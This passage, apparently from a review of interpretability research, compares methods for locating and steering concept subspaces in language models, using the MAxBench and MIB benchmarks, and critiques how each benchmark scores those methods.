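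The same tilt complicates the results of removing the axis. The model could often still write Spanish after the removal, and Srivastav suggests this is because language is partly redundant and spread over several dimensions. But in the example, a new probe still reaches 75% accuracy after removing (0.55, −1), even though the centroids differ along only one direction. With two languages, deleting the centroid difference at the same layers would make the centroids coincide on the calibration data. If the model still wrote Spanish then, Srivastav's explanation would be much more convincing.

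## Ten methods compared on six concepts

Every case so far used its own feature, models and tests, so we can't tell from them which method works best in general. In September 2026, Appapogu and colleagues compared ten methods on the same data in a benchmark called MAxBench. They used what each method found to push a model towards a concept, such as animals, and scored the text it wrote. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, instead copies parts of activations between prompts and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Because the two benchmarks measure different things, a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

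### Concepts, models and missing values

The six concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. The values of the first four are grouped into categories. For example, the 30 animals fall into six groups, such as mammals, birds and insects. For each value, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with it, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". The researchers removed the last word and stored the activation at the token before it, where the model predicts the value.

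They did this at one layer in each of four models: layer 17 of Gemma-3-1B, layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of Qwen-3.5-4B. They chose these layers partly because public sparse autoencoders exist for them. Steering towards a language worked at some layers and failed at others, so a method that does poorly at one of these layers might do better at another layer of the same model.

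They also fitted the methods to incomplete data. For concepts with categories, five of the ten splits left out a whole category, such as birds, and the other five left out individual values. For days and years, the splits left out random values. A good method should still find a subspace that contains the missing values.

### Subspaces with and without an offset

Five of the methods return an affine subspace. They all use the mean of the concept's activations as the offset, so they differ only in their directions:

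- Centroid differences give the same directions as PCA of the centroids.
- The linear probe gives the leading singular directions of its weights.
- The Schatten probe does the same, but its training penalises weights that span many dimensions.
- PCA of the individual activations ignores which value each one belongs to.
- Factor analysis also ignores the values, but looks for variation that several coordinates share.

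Factor analysis describes an activation as

x = μ + Wz + ε

where z is a short list of hidden factors, the columns of W are their directions, and ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the others, while two more have a variance of 5 each and tend to rise and fall together. With rank 1, PCA picks the first coordinate because it varies most. Factor analysis treats that coordinate as noise and picks the direction that the other two share.

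Three more methods use directions without an offset. The first uses a single mean difference between text with the concept and text without it. The second, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. The third uses the subspace spanned by up to 16 sparse autoencoder features that best separate the concept from other text.

### Regions and curves

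The mixture of factor analysers fits many factor analyses at once, each to its own region of activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. Region k has its own centroid and its own directions, so an activation there is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Training starts from clusters of similar activations. Gradient descent then adjusts each region's centroid, directions and frequency to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

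To assign a new activation to regions, we multiply each region's frequency by the activation's probability density under that region, then divide by the total over all regions. If there are two equally frequent regions with densities of 0.03 and 0.01, the activation belongs 75% to the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, one region covered film genres in general, and another covered different uses of the word "National".

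Appapogu and colleagues trained mixtures with 9,000 regions on general text. For each concept, they kept only the region most specific to it, which may cover only part of the concept. A region centred on mammals, for example, might miss birds and fish. Shafran and colleagues found that one theme, such as emotions, often extends over several neighbouring regions. When a language model judged 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

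The tenth method, spline fitting, draws a smooth curve through the centroids. It projects them onto a few principal components, then joins neighbouring centroids with cubic polynomials whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. A number s gives the position on the curve, so s = 2 is one value's centroid, s = 3 is the next, and s = 2.5 lies between them. For days of the week, the curve closes by joining Sunday to Monday. Because the method needs an order, Appapogu and colleagues tested it only on days.

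### Sampling points and steering with them

If a subspace contains the concept and nothing else, any point in it should make the model write about that concept, and different points should produce different values. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* also proposes testing subspaces by sampling from them. In MAxBench, a sampled point is

p = μ + Uz

where U is the basis and each coordinate of z comes from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. For the spline, the researchers instead draw s evenly along the curve. They then blend the point into the model's activation h:

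h′ = (1 − α)h + αp

They chose the strength α using five prompts unrelated to the concepts, and reduced it as the model generated more tokens. They tested on five other prompts with 30 sampled points each, which gave 150 texts.

To choose σ, they tried ten values between the lengths of the shortest and longest real activations, and kept the one that gave the most samples with a length in that range. This doesn't ensure that the samples resemble real activations. At rank 16, a random step has a typical length of 4σ, so even the smallest σ gives steps about four times as long as the shortest activation. Many samples may therefore be far from anything the model produces before an animal's name.

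### Four scores and a harmonic mean

Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, gave each text three scores from 0 to 2, for the concept, for fluency and for how well the text follows the prompt's instruction. The concept score is 2 if the text mentions a literal animal, 1 if it only uses an animal's name in another sense, such as a Jaguar car, and 0 otherwise.

The fourth score, diversity, also runs from 0 to 2. It measures how evenly the mentions are spread over individual values and over categories, using entropy. If a share pᵢ of the mentions goes to value i, the diversity of individual values is

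−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log Z

When the concept is days, Z is the number of possible values. For open-ended concepts such as animals, Z is the number of texts, 150. If the texts mention 30 animals equally often, this part of the score is log 30 / log 150, or 0.68. But it would also be 0.68 if 30 texts each mentioned a different animal and the other 120 mentioned none. This may be why the single mean difference has a diversity score of 1.42 in Gemma-3-1B despite a concept score of only 0.63.

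The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four scores:

4 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/diversity)

A low score on any one measure lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 1.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.62.

However, the formula combines averages over all the texts. Suppose half the texts mention animals but are gibberish, and the other half are fluent but don't mention animals. Concept and fluency then both average 1. If the other two scores are 1.5, the total is 1.2, even though no text is both fluent and about animals. Appapogu and colleagues also report a score without diversity, and their figures imply that they calculated it for each text before averaging. The gap in Gemma-3-1B between centroid differences and the single mean difference is even wider on this score, at 1.22 to 0.41.

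### The scores in four models

The table gives the main scores, along with those of two baselines. For the prompting baseline, the researchers told the model to talk about the concept and showed it three examples. For the other, they added noise in random directions to the offset.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid differences | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
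| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| PCA of individual activations | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Single mean difference | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
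| Offset with random directions | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

In Gemma-3-1B, the five affine methods are within 0.05 of one another, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. But these standard deviations seem to reflect differences between concepts more than sampling error. In Llama, they are 0.45 to 0.50 over all concepts but only 0.01 to 0.02 between splits of the weekday data. Comparing two methods concept by concept would therefore detect smaller differences than comparing their overall averages.

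Prompting is the best method in the three larger models. Gemma-3-1B often did not follow the request and had a concept score of 0.67, while the other models scored between 1.95 and 1.99. The mixture of factor analysers is the method whose ranking varies most between models. It ranks second to prompting in Qwen but does worse than the single mean difference in Llama and Gemma-3-27B, perhaps because a single region covers some concepts well and others badly.

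The texts also mentioned values missing from the training data. Gemma-3-1B produced an average of 72 unseen animals with centroid differences, compared with 41 with the single mean difference. This is weak evidence that the subspace contains those animals, because pushing a model towards animals in general can also make it produce unseen ones.

### How much of the gain comes from the offset

Suppose activations lie near (10, 3) before "Egypt", (10, −3) before "France", and (0, 0) in other text. The centroid difference is along the second axis, and the offset is (10, 0). Samples with the offset have the form (10, y), so they share the coordinate that distinguishes countries from other text. Without the offset, samples have the form (0, y), and blending them into an activation doesn't push the model to write about a country.

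The centroid method creates this situation by design, because it subtracts the common mean. The offset restores that common part, which a model needs to write about any country.

As expected, the affine versions beat the versions centred on zero in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, the affine methods' scores also changed little between rank 1 and rank 16. The single directions have no offset, so the large gap between them and the affine methods is not good evidence that the concepts need several dimensions. If the single directions' coefficient comes from the same Gaussian distribution around zero, they have another disadvantage, because half of the samples point away from the concept.

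In Gemma-3-1B, the offset with random directions scores 1.39, so the fitted directions add only about 0.2. In the other models this baseline scores 0.63 or less, and Appapogu and colleagues suggest that the directions matter more there. But noise from the random directions may have caused much of the drop. Fluency fell to 0.64 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen, so most of the text was probably too damaged to measure the offset's effect. Gemma-3-27B's text stayed fairly fluent, at 1.62, but its concept score was still only 0.36. A random subspace with the same rank as the fitted one, and steps of the same length, would be a fairer baseline.

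### The spline on days of the week

In Gemma-3-27B, the spline scored 1.93 on days, ahead of prompting at 1.87 and factor analysis at 1.84. In Qwen it scored 1.73, about the same as the affine methods and below prompting at 1.80. In Llama it scored 1.71, below all five affine methods.

Those scores are for splines fitted to all seven days, whereas the other methods were always fitted with some days withheld. When the researchers withheld days from the spline as well, it scored 1.84 in Gemma-3-27B, level with factor analysis. Its score fell to 1.64 in Qwen and 1.69 in Llama, below every affine method. Much of the spline's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra data.

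The test also provides little evidence about whether the curve between the days is meaningful, because a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday counts as a success if the model writes either day. The spline can therefore score high even if Llama treats weekdays as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues found.

### Control is not evidence of use

A method can score well on MAxBench without finding the subspace the model uses. Prompting, for example, has the highest score in three models but doesn't identify a subspace. The score measures how well a method controls the output. This matters for steering a model, but it doesn't show how the model represents animals when nobody intervenes.

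A sampled point could also change the output through directions that are normally dormant, as in the dispute over subspace patching. The affine methods don't search for such directions, but their large random steps may still create activations that the model never produces. The training activations come from the token just before the concept word, so the subspace may mostly encode the model's next word. It might contain little of the information about lions that the model represents when "lion" appears earlier in a text.

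Appapogu and colleagues ran a control with unrelated nouns, such as "king", "sky" and "door". They expected low scores that would rise with the rank, because these nouns should not share a low-dimensional subspace. Gemma-3-1B and Llama showed this pattern. But in Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods in Qwen, some real concepts scored below the random nouns. Either the methods failed to find those concepts, or a high score requires less shared structure than assumed.

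The judge adds further uncertainty. It assigns the concept, fluency and instruction scores and extracts the values for the diversity score, so its mistakes affect all four. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that such judges sometimes disagree with people. With only five test prompts, the results could also shift if a few prompts suit one concept better than another.

### MIB and known causal variables

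*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods using interchange interventions, the patches that DAS is trained on. Part of the benchmark starts from an algorithm that the model might follow. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position.

Suppose the original question has options A to D with the right answer second, and another question has options W to Z with the right answer third. We copy some features from the other question's activation into the original's. If those features encode the right answer's position, the model should now answer C, the third letter in the original question. If they encode its letter, the model should answer Y. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy.

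Besides DAS, Mueller and colleagues tested three methods that start from a fixed set of directions and learn a mask, which selects the directions to copy. These were the plain coordinates of the activation, its principal components, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. They also tried copying the whole activation. The table shows three variables in Llama-3.1-8B, with the average accuracy over layers and the accuracy at the best layer in brackets:

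| Method | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask on plain coordinates | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask on principal components | 53% (74%) | 62% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

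DAS usually performs best, followed by masks on plain coordinates. Principal components and autoencoder features generally do no better than those coordinates. Mueller and colleagues suspect that principal components do badly on the answer's position because they were estimated from only about 100 examples.

DAS's lead is unsurprising because it learns its directions from the same kind of patches that the benchmark scores. The masks use those patches too, but can only select from a fixed set of directions. DAS is not the best method for every variable. For the answer letter on a set of science questions, copying the whole activation at the best layer worked every time in both Llama and Gemma-2-2B, while DAS worked 99% of the time in Llama and 94% in Gemma-2-2B.

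The carry was hard for every method. Because of how the test pairs were designed, a patch with no effect would be right about 25% of the time. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma-2-2B results to be at chance and the Llama results to show only faint signs of success. Dalton's search for a carry in Olmo also failed.

MIB comes closer than MAxBench to testing what a model uses, because each patch has to produce a specific change. But a subspace can still score well on MIB by working through a dormant route. Testing on held-out data rules out simple memorisation, but not a dormant route that works on both the training and test data.

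Shafran and colleagues later ran their mixture of factor analysers on MIB, using a mask to select centroids and directions. It outscored DAS on continents, by 85.7% to 84.2% in Gemma-2-2B and by 81.6% to 81.1% in Llama. It scored lower than DAS on countries, languages and multiple-choice questions, where the gap in Llama was 21 points. They tested on the validation data and took the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues, so the narrow wins on continents are weak evidence.

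Letting the mask choose only centroids in Gemma made almost no difference for continents, languages and countries, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 80% to 39%. An activation's region may be enough to identify a city's continent, whereas the position of an answer depends on variation within regions.

### Why the ranking depends on the test

Three of MAxBench's four scores come from AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025. AxBench tests steering towards one concept at a time. In its tests, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and steering methods were generally somewhat less effective than prompting. One forerunner of MIB for comparisons based on patching was CausalGym (2024), which covers only linguistic tasks.

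ReFT-r1's ranking depends heavily on the details of the comparison. Shafran and colleagues used a version of AxBench's test that scores only concept and fluency, and found that ReFT-r1 and prompting beat their mixture, which beat sparse autoencoders and mean differences in most settings. In MAxBench, however, ReFT-r1 scores below sparse autoencoders in all four models.

Shafran and colleagues added the direction to the activation and reported the result for the best of 15 strengths, whereas Appapogu and colleagues blended in samples centred on zero. Appapogu and colleagues had also tried adding directions, but the model then kept naming the same few values, which lowered diversity. A direction that reliably makes a model mention a dog is useful in AxBench, but MAxBench also rewards mentions of other animals, such as cats and sparrows.

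The offset accounts for much of the affine methods' success in MAxBench, but it cancels in MIB because MIB's patches copy the difference between two activations. PCA can therefore tie with the best methods in MAxBench largely because of its offset, while the offset doesn't help it in MIB. MAxBench also keeps the principal components with the most variance, whereas MIB trains a mask to choose them.

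Neither benchmark compares centroid differences with DAS, because MIB omits centroid differences and MAxBench omits DAS. The country prompts from MAxBench could be used to compare them. Patching from the prompt about the Great Pyramid into one about the Eiffel Tower should change the answer from France to Egypt. Patching removes the effect of the offset, so any difference between the affine methods would come from their directions. DAS could be trained on the same pairs, with some countries held out.
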